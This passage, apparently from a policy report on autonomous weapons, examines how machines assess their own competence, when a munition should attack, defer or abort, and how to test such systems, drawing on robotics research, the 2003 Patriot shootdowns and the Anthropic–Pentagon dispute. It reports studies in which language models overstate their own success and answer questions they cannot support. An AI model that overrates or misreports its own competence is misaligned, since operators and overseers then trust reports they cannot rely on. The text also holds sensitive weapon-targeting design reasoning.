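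BAE said in 2020 that it would demonstrate MindfuL on prototype hardware later that year, but the 2022 results are from simulation only. DOT&E's *CAML* (2023), a page from the Pentagon's operational test office, lists the program among relevant research, and DARPA's *CAML* now describes it as complete. Neither page mentions a weapon that uses the results. There is no public evidence that the program's software reached a fielded weapon, though a military might not announce it if it had.

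### Simulating many futures

DARPA also funded university research on forecasts. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, had a robot simulate its task many times before starting. The method has four steps:

1. The developers let the robot act at random and record what happens. They use the recordings to train a world model, a network that predicts what state the robot and its surroundings will be in next.
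2. Before a task, the robot measures its real starting state once.
3. Its planner chooses an action, and the world model draws one possible next state at random from its predictions. The two steps alternate until the simulated task ends.
4. The system repeats the whole simulation, for example 100 times, and reports the share of runs that meet the user's definition of success.

In one test, a simulated arm had to push a ball to a target. The resulting report was "83% confidence in ball reaching target within 15 seconds". The same simulation runs can also produce other forecasts, such as a 4% chance that the ball will exceed a certain speed.

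The researchers scored their forecasts with the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/*M*) Σᵢ (*f*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

*M* is the number of forecasts, *f*ᵢ is the forecast probability of success, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if the real attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always forecasts 50 percent scores 0.25. The table compares their world model, which has a memory of earlier steps, with one that has no memory and one that predicts a single future. Each score covers repeated attempts to push the ball or to balance a pole on a moving cart.

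| Task | With memory | Without memory | Single future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, no added noise | 0.118 | 0.123 | 0.139 |
| Pole, random disturbances | 0.175 | 0.313 | 0.485 |
| Ball, no added noise | 0.084 | 0.246 | 0.139 |
| Ball, random disturbances | 0.119 | 0.140 | 0.206 |
| Ball, arm strength hidden | 0.060 | 0.211 | 0.141 |

A model that predicts a single future can forecast only success or failure, so its Brier score is the share of forecasts that were wrong. With random disturbances, it was wrong about the pole nearly half the time. The model with memory did much better. Both tasks were simple, however. Four numbers describe the pole and cart, twelve describe the arm and ball, and neither task involved recognizing anything in a camera image.

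A forecast of 83 percent from 100 runs has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. More runs would shrink that margin but wouldn't correct an error in the world model itself. Acharya and colleagues state that their model captures only the randomness it can learn from the data, and they leave out-of-distribution situations to future work. Suppose the munition's world model had learned only from summer ranges where every large tracked vehicle was a tank. It would simulate the town as if that were true there too, and could forecast 83 percent over yards full of harvesters. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* makes the general point that an agent's confidence may be unwarranted because the data behind it come largely from the agent's own version of the task.

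A second model may help by estimating whether the first forecast is correct, as in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023). That model also needs training data, so a munition would need past cases in which its forecasts had failed.

### Updating the forecast during the task

A forecast made at launch goes out of date if the snow begins later. Repeating the simulations constantly would use too much computing power, so the robot in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) repeats them only after a surprise. The surprise index is the total probability of all outcomes that were less likely, under the robot's world model, than the one observed. Suppose the model gives a 60 percent chance of seeing no craters ahead, 30 percent for one, 7 percent for two and 3 percent for three. If the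 robot sees one crater, the index is 10 percent. If it sees two, the index is 3 percent, which is below the 5 percent threshold, so the robot makes a new forecast.

The researchers tested this method on a simulated delivery robot that could choose among three destinations, with 100 attempts under each condition. When the obstacles stayed where the map showed them, the method did no better than a single forecast at the start. When the researchers moved the obstacles without updating the robot's map, the robot completed significantly more deliveries with the method than with the single forecast.

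*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* describes trials of a revised version on a real wheeled robot in a laboratory space of 4 by 10 meters. The robot drove over sandbags or met a cardboard box in its path. The measure of surprise responded much as it had in simulation, but the researchers had made perception easy by putting coded tags on the obstacles so that the robot could identify them and by tracking its position with a camera system in the room.

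The check for surprise took 0.003 seconds in the simulated trials, but each new forecast took about 46 seconds, even with only ten simulated runs. A munition flying at 100 kilometers per hour would cover about 1.3 kilometers in that time. Faster computers or simpler world models could shorten the delay.

Faster computing wouldn't help if the system never detects the surprise. If scouts have reported tanks near the town, the world model predicts tanks there. If the recognition software then mislabels a harvester as a tank, the label matches the prediction, so nothing triggers a new forecast.

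### Learning where perception fails

*Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2021) addresses errors in a robot's perception. The robot estimated distances by comparing images from two cameras. During training it also carried a more accurate depth camera, which supplied the correct distances. One network learned which patches of an image tend to produce wrong distances, such as those showing reflective or textureless surfaces. A second model learned from recorded failures which of those errors lead to a collision or leave the robot stuck. The robot then planned routes that avoided places where it was likely to fail.

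Splitting the problem in two made better use of scarce data. Serious breakdowns are rare, but perception errors are common, so the first network had plenty of examples. A single network that predicted failure directly from images did about as well in a familiar environment but much worse in a new one.

In a simulated town that the system had not seen before, it correctly predicted more than 70 percent of failures of each type. On one floor of a real building, the robot drove more than 1.5 kilometers and completed all 20 of its tasks. A comparison planner that avoided only places where it had already failed completed 16. In a maze, the robot completed all 11 tasks and the comparison planner completed 8. These are strong results for a real machine, but the tests involved few tasks and a slow ground vehicle driving indoors.

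Most of the wrong predictions involved causes of failure that looked very different from the training examples. A forecaster trained on the munition's mistakes with netting and smoke could still miss its mistakes with harvesters. A munition that destroys itself also can't return with a record of its mistakes, so developers would have to collect examples by flying its camera and software over vehicles whose identity they already know. Including farm machinery in those flights would help a great deal, but developers would have to anticipate the need for it.

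### Whether operators make better choices

A supervised weapon's self-assessment is useful only if people respond to it sensibly. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) recruited 155 people online to guide a simulated robot to a goal. Participants could drive the robot, let it drive itself or abort the task. Debris knocked the robot off course when it drove itself, and falling into a crater ended the task. Participants lost five bonus points for failing, three for aborting and a tenth of a point for each manual move, so they had a reason to let the robot drive when it could.

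In some tasks, the robot displayed its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". The software based the rating on 100 simulated runs for one group and picked it at random for another. Teams that received the simulation-based ratings failed significantly less often than they did without any rating. They also aborted more often, which may be worthwhile when a failure does more harm than an aborted task.

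Participants took more control when they saw a bad rating and left more to the robot when they saw a good one, and they tended to do this whether or not the rating was accurate. An operator who saw "very good confidence" beside a harvester might therefore approve a strike she would have questioned without the display. The result doesn't transfer directly to soldiers, who would have training and much more at stake, but it gives testers a reason to measure a confidence display's accuracy before they count it as a safeguard.

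*‘I’m Confident This Will End Poorly’* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), a related online study by the same team, also found that such reports improved performance and helped people judge when to rely on the robot. Neither study involved weapons.

### What language models know about their own limits

A language model could contribute to a mistaken strike even if it doesn't run on the munition. A staff officer might ask it to summarize the scouts' reports and propose an attack area, or let it assign targets to several drones. The model would need to detect when the reports don't support a plan.

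Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. Every model they tested was overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except among Anthropic's Claude models. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they went along.

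Overconfidence of this kind leads to bad decisions even when models make roughly rational choices given their own estimates, as they did in that study. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports a large gap between predicted and actual success for models that judged their own work after finishing a task. One predicted success 77 percent of the time and succeeded 22 percent of the time. If success were worth one point and failure lost one, a planner that trusted the forecast would expect to gain 0.54 points per attempt but would lose 0.56 on average. Asking the models to search their work for faults tended to give the best-calibrated estimates, but the models were still overconfident.

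If the model correctly ranks tasks by how likely it is to succeed, developers can partly correct its estimates by replacing a claimed 77 percent with the recorded success rate for tasks given that estimate. As with the munition's confidence figure, this calibration may not hold in unfamiliar situations. After seeing their own failures, some models in the Barkan study became less overconfident and then made better decisions, while others did not.

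A planning model should also be able to decline to answer. If the scouts' report doesn't establish whether the vehicles in the yards are military, the right response is to say so. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested this ability with 20 datasets that include questions with missing information, false assumptions or no agreed answer. Even the best models often answered when they should have declined. Larger models were no better, and training for step-by-step reasoning made models worse at declining, even though it improved their accuracy on answerable questions. Careful instructions helped somewhat.

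Part of the problem may be that models' answers don't express everything the models have computed. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to reflect this in their answers. A monitor that reads a model's internal activity might therefore catch cases that the model's answers don't reveal.

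Developers can also train models to abstain. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trained a model to give "I don't know" as an explicit answer and tested it on 8,220 questions from *AbstentionBench*, about 45 percent of which are unanswerable. The benchmark sorts questions only into answerable and unanswerable, so it can't show whether a model declines a question that has an answer but is too hard for it, which is the case that matters for a competence boundary.

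Developers have since replaced many of the models in the 2025 studies, so the exact figures may not hold for the strongest systems of December 2026. But in the Barkan results, self-knowledge did not reliably improve as models became more capable, which is still a reason to test it separately.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use of its Claude models. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026), the company would not let Claude spy on Americans en masse or "kill without a human hand". Anthropic based the second limit largely on reliability. In a February statement, chief executive Dario Amodei argued that current frontier models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might be important for national defense. The Pentagon demanded access for every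 lawful use and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

The studies of overconfidence partly support Amodei's argument, since a weapon that relied on a language model to judge its own competence would be overconfident too. But the studies tested models on questions and computer tasks, not target recognition, and a weapon could use a separate monitor. The Pentagon's position also doesn't require much trust in the models. Directive 3000.09 already requires the department to test autonomous weapons. One could argue that the department's testers, who know the mission, are better placed than a supplier to decide what is reliable enough, but this argument depends on the quality of the tests.

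The court cases over the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic concerned the government's power to exclude a supplier. The judges did not have to decide what error rate would make a model fit to control a weapon, and neither case established one. *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026) quotes a CNN report that a federal judge, Rita Lin, found on August 27 that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reported that an appeals court sided with the Pentagon on September 25 in a case about a parallel designation under a different law.

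## What the weapon does once it is in doubt

A forecast of success gives a weapon an estimate of its chance of making a mistake. Its designers still have to choose the level of risk at which it stops attacking, and what it does instead. Choosing the level of risk has a standard mathematical answer, but what the weapon should do instead depends on the situation. A munition that does not attack over a quiet village harms nobody, while a ship that holds fire under missile attack may sink.

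### Weighing an error against a deferral

Most work on this choice starts from a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970 and that Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, restate and extend. Suppose the munition over the snowy town has a chance *p* of being wrong about a target. A wrong engagement costs *W*, a deferral costs *D*, and a correct attack costs nothing. Over many such targets, attacking costs *pW* on average and deferring costs *D*, so attacking is cheaper only if:

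*pW* < *D*, which means *p* < *D*/*W*

A commander or official has to choose the penalties for a wrong attack and for deferring. If she considers one strike on a harvester as bad as 200 deferrals, *D*/*W* is 1/200, and the munition may attack only when its chance of error is below 0.5 percent. With a penalty of 1 for deferring, the expected penalty for attacking is 0.6 at a 0.3 percent chance of error and 4 at 2 percent. The munition only has to determine whether the risk is above or below the threshold, not its exact value, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out.

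The rule needs a trustworthy estimate of the chance of error. According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), it is optimal only for someone who knows the true probabilities exactly, which is impossible in practice. The munition's own confidence score would be a poor substitute. The summer tank and the snow-covered harvester both scored 95 percent, which implies a 5 percent chance of error, so the munition would defer on both. If glare pushed an object's score up to 99.7 percent, the munition would attack it.

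The weights are hard to choose as well. Franc and colleagues mention the difficulty of comparing losses in different units, and here the units are minutes and lives. The weight of a deferral also changes with the situation, which the version of Chow's rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows for. If the tanks are about to overrun a friendly position, a deferral might count ten times as much, and the threshold would rise to 5 percent.

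### Errors against the share of cases handled

Officials who cannot agree on how to weigh the possible outcomes can instead set a limit on errors and let the weapon handle as many cases as that limit permits. Researchers call the share of cases in which a system acts its coverage, and the error rate among those cases its selective risk. The table covers 1,000 invented scenes in which the munition has labeled an object a tank, starting with those where its chance of error is lowest. Each row adds a group of scenes to the ones above it. The last column uses the 200-to-1 weights.

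| Chance of error in this group | Scenes in group | Coverage so far | Error rate among attacks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 600 | 60% | 0.10% | 520 |
| 0.4% | 200 | 80% | 0.18% | 480 |
| 2% | 100 | 90% | 0.38% | 780 |
| 10% | 60 | 96% | 0.98% | 1,920 |
| 40% | 40 | 100% | 2.54% | 5,080 |

The risk-coverage curve plots the error rate against coverage. A munition with a useless self-assessment would defer at random, so its curve would be flat at 2.54 percent. The further the actual curve lies below that line, the more useful the self-assessment is.

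Franc and colleagues proved that setting costs, capping the error rate and demanding a minimum coverage all lead to the same kind of strategy, in which the system ranks cases by their chance of error and applies a cutoff. The cutoffs can differ, however. Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.5 percent stops after the second row, where the total cost is lowest. A requirement that no more than 0.5 percent of attacks be wrong would also admit the third row and about 11 scenes from the fourth, each with a 10 percent chance of error, because the many safe attacks bring down the average. This would roughly double the total cost, to about 990. A program office that writes "0.5 percent" into a requirement therefore has to specify whether the figure limits the chance of error for each attack or the average across attacks.

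### When the operator can be wrong too

Chow's rule treats a deferral as a fixed cost, as if the person receiving it always answered correctly. Newer research, called learning to defer, drops that assumption. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) describes it as a generalization in which a system can pass a case to one or more experts who differ in skill and cost. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) starts from the simplest form, in which the system defers whenever the expert is at least as likely as the machine to be right about that input. In another version, in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026), the system defers only if the machine's expected loss exceeds the expert's by a set margin, which keeps it from deferring too often.

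In the munition's case, let *h* be the chance that asking leads to a wrong engagement because the operator approves it. The expected loss from asking is then *D* + *hW*, so the munition should attack without asking only if *p* is below *D*/*W* + *h*. It can also abort without asking. Suppose the expected loss from aborting is 3, because the brigade is certain to lose the target.

| Chance of a wrong attack after asking (*h*) | Cost of asking | Cheapest alternative to attacking | Munition attacks alone below |
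|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | Ask | 0.5% |
| 0.5% | 2 | Ask | 1% |
| 2% | 5 | Abort | 1.5% |

The munition gets more freedom to attack alone when its operator is worse. The arithmetic is correct, but this would be a strange policy, and an official could reasonably keep the limit at 0.5 percent and accept more lost targets.

Testers would have to measure *h* on the scenes the munition sends to the operator, which are the difficult ones. An operator who identifies 99 percent of ordinary pictures correctly may do much worse with a snow-covered harvester seen at an angle over a grainy video link.

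Human accuracy also changes during a shift. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7 percent in the early morning to 71.7 percent in the late morning. Their method adjusts how often the system defers to the expert based on the expert's recent record. In tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, it consistently beat methods that assume the expert's accuracy is constant, though the experts were simulated. The method also requires feedback on whether earlier answers were right, and a brigade may never find out what its munition hit.

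### Five fallbacks and when each is unsafe

The directive's stop-or-ask clause does not specify how a weapon should behave while it waits or after it stops. Designers have roughly five options.

| Fallback | What the weapon does | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Keeps tracking the target without attacking | An incoming missile is seconds away |
| Loiter | Circles until an operator answers | Fuel is low, or enemy fire could bring it down on houses |
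| Return | Flies back to its launch area | It may land armed among friendly troops, or jamming has cut its navigation |
| Abort | Breaks off and crashes or explodes on empty ground chosen in advance | It cannot reach any empty ground |
| Disarm | Makes the warhead safe | The fuse may fail, or somebody may recover the explosive |

A missile in its last seconds of flight can only turn aside or destroy itself, because it is too late to loiter or return. Over a town, the falling wreckage can still do harm. A munition has more choices while it is circling, so a designer would want it to assess the scene before it dives. But its picture is sharpest at the end of the dive, when the target fills the frame. A sensible design would check at both points and have an abort route ready for the second.

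For a defensive weapon, holding fire can be the most dangerous choice. According to slides on the Patriot air defense system from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), failing to launch at a real ballistic missile could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. Suppose the figures are 1,000 and 10, and *p* is the chance that the radar track is a friendly aircraft. Firing kills 10*p* people on average and holding fire kills 1,000(1 − *p*), so firing kills fewer people unless *p* is above 99 percent. These numbers assume a missile that would hit a crowded place, perhaps with a chemical warhead. For a missile aimed at a single radar crew, the two death tolls would be much closer, and the case for waiting would be stronger.

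### Run-time assurance

Engineers can enforce some limits without relying on the learned software. In run-time assurance, a complex controller flies the weapon while a much simpler monitor checks each step:

1. The complex controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor calculates where the weapon would be after that action, and whether a simple backup controller could still keep it within its limits from there.
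3. If so, the action goes ahead.
4. If not, the backup controller takes over.

Developers have to verify only the monitor and the backup, which can be small enough for exhaustive checks and proofs that aren't feasible for a neural network. The US Air Force has flown a system of this type in F-16 fighters since 2014. It calculates whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground and, if the pilot doesn't react, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

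The monitor could keep the munition inside the box. At 100 kilometers per hour and a 30-degree bank, the munition needs about 136 meters to turn away from a boundary straight ahead. One second of delay adds 28 meters and navigation error adds 20, so the backup has to take control 184 meters from the edge. The monitor could also enforce the time window, or block the arming signal until a valid approval message arrives from the operator.

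No comparably simple program can check whether an object is a tank. Developers could prove that a monitor always blocks arming when a novelty detector's score falls below the threshold, but that proof would not show that the score is accurate. A perfectly verified monitor would still allow arming against every unfamiliar object that the detector missed. The method also needs a backup action that is always safe. An aircraft can usually climb, but a munition with two minutes of fuel over a built-up area may have no safe option.

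### Whether an operator is there and can help

Asking is useful only if somebody can answer. Let *ℓ* be the chance that the link works and the operator replies in time, and suppose the munition aborts if no reply comes. The cost of asking becomes:

*D* + *ℓhW* + (1 − *ℓ*)*A*

With *D* at 1, *h* at 0.5 percent, *W* at 200 and the loss *A* from aborting at 3, the expected loss from asking is 4 − 2*ℓ*. This is lower than the loss from aborting immediately only if *ℓ*, the chance of a timely answer, is above one half. Where jamming is heavy, a munition in doubt should usually abort.

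The Pentagon faced this problem with the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a weapon developed after the 1991 Gulf War that could fly up to 70 miles and search 62 square miles for mobile missile launchers. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), by former deputy defense secretary Robert Work, recounts that the weapon passed its tests but that officials never fielded it because they considered the risk of unintended engagements too high. A data link would have let it consult an operator, but it would have added cost and given an enemy something to attack.

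An operator may not respond in time even when the link works. In a 2017 simulator study of 26 drivers, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how long people took to resume control of a self-driving car when it asked them to in a non-emergency. The average was about 4.5 seconds, or about 6 seconds if they had been reading, and individual times ranged from 2 to 26 seconds. The munition covers about 170 meters in 6 seconds and 720 meters in 26. Identifying a vehicle under snow is harder than taking the wheel, so an operator who was doing something else would probably need longer.

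One person may also supervise many weapons. If *N* munitions each send *q* queries per minute and each answer takes *s* minutes, the operator has *Nqs* minutes of work every minute. If 30 munitions each send one query every five minutes and each answer takes 20 seconds, the operator has two minutes of work every minute. Even 15 munitions would take up all of the operator's time, leaving none to notice a problem that no munition had reported.

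An operator with enough time may still agree with the machine too readily. Psychologists call this automation bias, which *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) defines as unwarranted over-reliance on automation. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task, with or without an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. Students followed the aid's wrong recommendations about 65 percent of the time, although accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

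An operator who relies on the munition to report trouble may likewise stop watching for trouble, and miss the harvester when the munition sends no query. The students were not trained crews, but the experience of Patriot crews, who were trained, suggests that training can make the problem worse.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and killed three people. The cases show what supervising crews do when a machine is wrong and signals no uncertainty, although Patriot classifies radar tracks with programmed rules rather than a neural network. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by a US Army psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, describes the automatic mode as mostly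 all-or-nothing, with few points where operators can influence an engagement. Engineers had adapted its logic from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where far fewer objects can be confused with a target.

A British Tornado was the first aircraft lost. It was returning to its base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. on March 23, the second of a pair, and had just begun to descend. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming directly at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft a coded identification request and got no reply. The track met all the classification criteria, the crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defense. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

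The British inquiry found that the programmed criteria were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that the cockpit may not have displayed. A second, unencrypted identification mode could have helped, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew had only a radio relay through a neighboring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

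*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder failure and found no negligence. The Ministry of Defence listed the transponder as one of eight contributing factors. The ministry's broader account is more convincing because a missing reply proves little when transponders are known to fail. The ministry also judged that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Holding fire for part of that minute might therefore have saved the Tornado, but it would have risked the crew's own lives if the missile had been real.

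Two days later, according to SpaceNews, a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the attack hit a radar.

As a safeguard, commanders then put the launchers on standby while leaving the batteries in automatic mode, so that nothing could fire until somebody had taken a second look. On April 2, a Navy F/A-18 was flying back to its carrier past Karbala when Patriot displayed a ballistic missile track. In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference between radars had produced a false track. The officer in charge at the battalion command post ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. He either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order allowed the first available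 launcher to fire. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile with its own seeker, found the F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing Lieutenant Nathan White.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarizes the official findings somewhat differently. One battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command center, which designated it as one. A second battery then made the same mistake. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the center ordered two launches. The accounts may describe the same order, since Hawley considers "ready" equivalent to an order to fire in those circumstances. They also differ on discipline. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, while Central Command announced that no action was warranted. Senior officers may have rejected the board's recommendation.

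In both accounts, the second look failed. In Hawley's version, the fallback was a hold that could not be ended safely, because the step that ended it also started the attack. In the official version, several stations agreed for the same bad reason, much as several neural networks trained on the same pictures can all mistake a harvester for a tank. Having two operators confirm a munition's label for a target would help little if both saw only that label and the same image.

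Two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units, or 18 percent, were friendly fire. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days, so some 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, and even a very rare error was likely to occur. Although the classifier seldom erred, the friendly-fire rate shows how little a crew could infer from a missile classification.

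The board found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. This would have suited a heavy missile attack, but not a sky with roughly 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had weakened.

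Hawley's 2007 report traces the problem further back, to trials that had shown Patriot misclassifying tracks. The developers did not fully fix this, and the crews' training never covered it. Hawley warns against blaming operators too much for doing what the Army had taught them. This matters for any weapon that defers to a person. The Army had evidence of the limits of Patriot's competence, but the people who were supposed to catch its errors did not receive it.

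Later training encouraged crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in trials, particularly when events departed from the script. Crews in other services have struggled too. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter that its crew took for a missile. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes an investigation's finding that the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, even though a voice on the radio had called "Stop shooting at us." On December 4, 2026, an F-16 went down in the Middle East after what the military called "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft, according to The Daily News' *‘Incorrect targeting’ cited in US jet crash* (2026). The phrase could refer to pilot error, machine error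 or both.

### Lost targets and provoked deferrals

Military critics object that a duty to consult people would make some weapons useless. CNAS describes a bomb dispenser that releases 40 submunitions over a group of vehicles. Each picks its own target within seconds, so keeping a person in control would take 40 operators. Work argues that commanders denied such weapons might turn to unguided ones, which could cause more collateral damage. Hawley, despite his criticism of Patriot, accepts that a large missile attack could overwhelm operators who stay too closely involved.

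Patriot's later history supports this objection. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get that approval; the Iraqi types in the MIT OpenCourseWare slides have flight times of only three to seven minutes. In Hawley's view, the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more missiles came, so nobody learned how much the restriction would have weakened the defense.

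Part of the reply is that a weapon can stop without an operator. Each of the 40 submunitions could hold fire if its sensor results were doubtful, which would satisfy the stop-or-ask clause. The brigade would lose some targets but need no extra staff. For defense against missiles, officials can set the penalty for deferring so high that the weapon almost always fires, and keep friendly aircraft away by other means. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for this purpose. It also wanted operators to have more control over Patriot's major actions, although it expected future conflicts to be more demanding.

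Robert Work also questions whether people are the safer choice. He cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan which found that misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties caused by American forces, and that people had made most of the misidentifications. But people also made most of the identifications in that war, so the figure doesn't establish that machines would have made fewer mistakes. As in learning to defer, the relevant comparison is between the operator's error rate and the machine's on the same doubtful scenes.

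An enemy who disguises tanks to look unfamiliar can also provoke deferrals on purpose, and each query would use the munition's fuel and the operator's attention. With the 200-to-1 weights, 100 provoked deferrals count only half as much as one wrong engagement. If losing those 100 attacks would lose the battle, the weights are wrong. Chow's rule gives every deferral the same weight, but the hundredth may matter far more than the first. The directive lets officials allow for this, since it does not treat never engaging as the way to minimize failure. They should increase the weight on deferrals before the battle rather than leave a frustrated crew to switch off the detector during it.

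An enemy could still exploit a weapon that did not defer, however. A munition that attacks whatever scores as a tank will also attack plywood decoys, and an enemy who parks real tanks beside harvesters can draw it onto the harvesters. With deferral, a sudden run of queries from one area is at least a sign to the operator that something there has changed. She can send a reconnaissance drone, choose a different weapon or approve the targets herself, provided the link is working.

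## Designing tests with situations the system has not seen

If a munition is meant to stop in unfamiliar scenes, testers have to try it in such scenes before anyone fields it. But they can stage only scenes that somebody has thought of, and developers who have thought of the same scenes can train the software on them. Once the software has learned to recognize snow-covered harvesters, for example, a trial with snow-covered harvesters no longer shows what the munition does in an unfamiliar scene.

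Testers can make a situation new to the software by keeping similar images out of its training data, and new to the developers by keeping the situation secret. But they cannot stage a situation that nobody has imagined, so they have to infer how the system would handle one from how it handles the situations they can stage. Test designs differ in how well they support that inference.

### Keeping a whole condition out of training

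Developers normally test on pictures they held back from training, but Lohn (2020) points out in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that these almost always come from the same set as the training pictures. Suppose the munition's developers have 50,000 pictures, 5,000 of them with snow, and hold back a random tenth. About 500 of the held-back pictures will show snow, but so will about 4,500 of the training pictures, so the test measures how the system performs in snowy conditions like those it was trained on.

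To test how the software handles unfamiliar snow, the developers have to remove all 5,000 snowy pictures from the training data, retrain the software and test it on the removed pictures. They can do the same with all pictures of one kind of vehicle or all pictures from a faulty camera. For each withheld condition, the table gives invented results for 1,000 scenes in which the software reports an armored vehicle.

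| Withheld condition | Wrong reports | Wrong reports it deferred on | Wrong attacks | Correct reports it deferred on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 200 | 140 | 60 | 160 of 800 |
| Farm machinery | 400 | 80 | 320 | 30 of 600 |
| Fogged lens | 300 | 285 | 15 | 420 of 700 |

The munition deferred on 56 percent of its mistakes overall, but the rate differed widely between the three conditions. It deferred on 70 percent of its mistakes in snow and only 20 percent of those with farm machinery. With a fogged lens, it avoided almost every wrong attack but also deferred on 60 percent of the real tanks. That may be acceptable for a lens fault, since the operator can launch another munition.

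Fully withholding a condition from a system is difficult. Developers often start from a network that someone else trained on a huge public collection of photographs, which probably includes snow and tractors. Using the withheld pictures to set the novelty detector's threshold also exposes the system to them. Testers need the full training history to rule out such exposure, and they may not get it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists as one data problem that government testers sometimes cannot access or duplicate key data held by vendors.

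The software in this test also differs from the software in the weapon, which will have been trained on snow because the 5,000 snow pictures are too useful to discard. The test therefore measures how well a training method and a type of detector cope with missing conditions in general. Krumpl and colleagues found that detection varied with the training method even among networks of one design, so the result may not carry over to the final version. A program office can avoid this problem by permanently leaving one condition out of training, perhaps a rare kind of vehicle, and testing the actual weapon on it, but the munition will then be worse at recognizing that vehicle.

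### Sealed scenarios

An independent team can write test scenes that the developers never see. Nobody opens the scenes until the developers have frozen the software and the detector's threshold. This prevents training on the test, but it relies on the team to think of situations the developers missed.

Such a team should work from evidence rather than brainstorming. It can consult crop calendars, weather records and accident reports, and study how soldiers actually use their equipment. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for static targets such as buildings, which crews later learned to drop on moving vehicles. A brigade could similarly start using an open-country munition at the edge of a village because it worked there once.

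A structured method called system-theoretic process analysis also helps. Analysts take each command that a person or program can give and work out how it could do harm if it came too early, too late or not at all. The guidebook describes a team that did this for an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, after the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes but before the flight tests. The team found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. Some handovers between human and machine were ambiguous. This is good evidence that a systematic search finds problems a conventional review misses, although it can't show how many remained.

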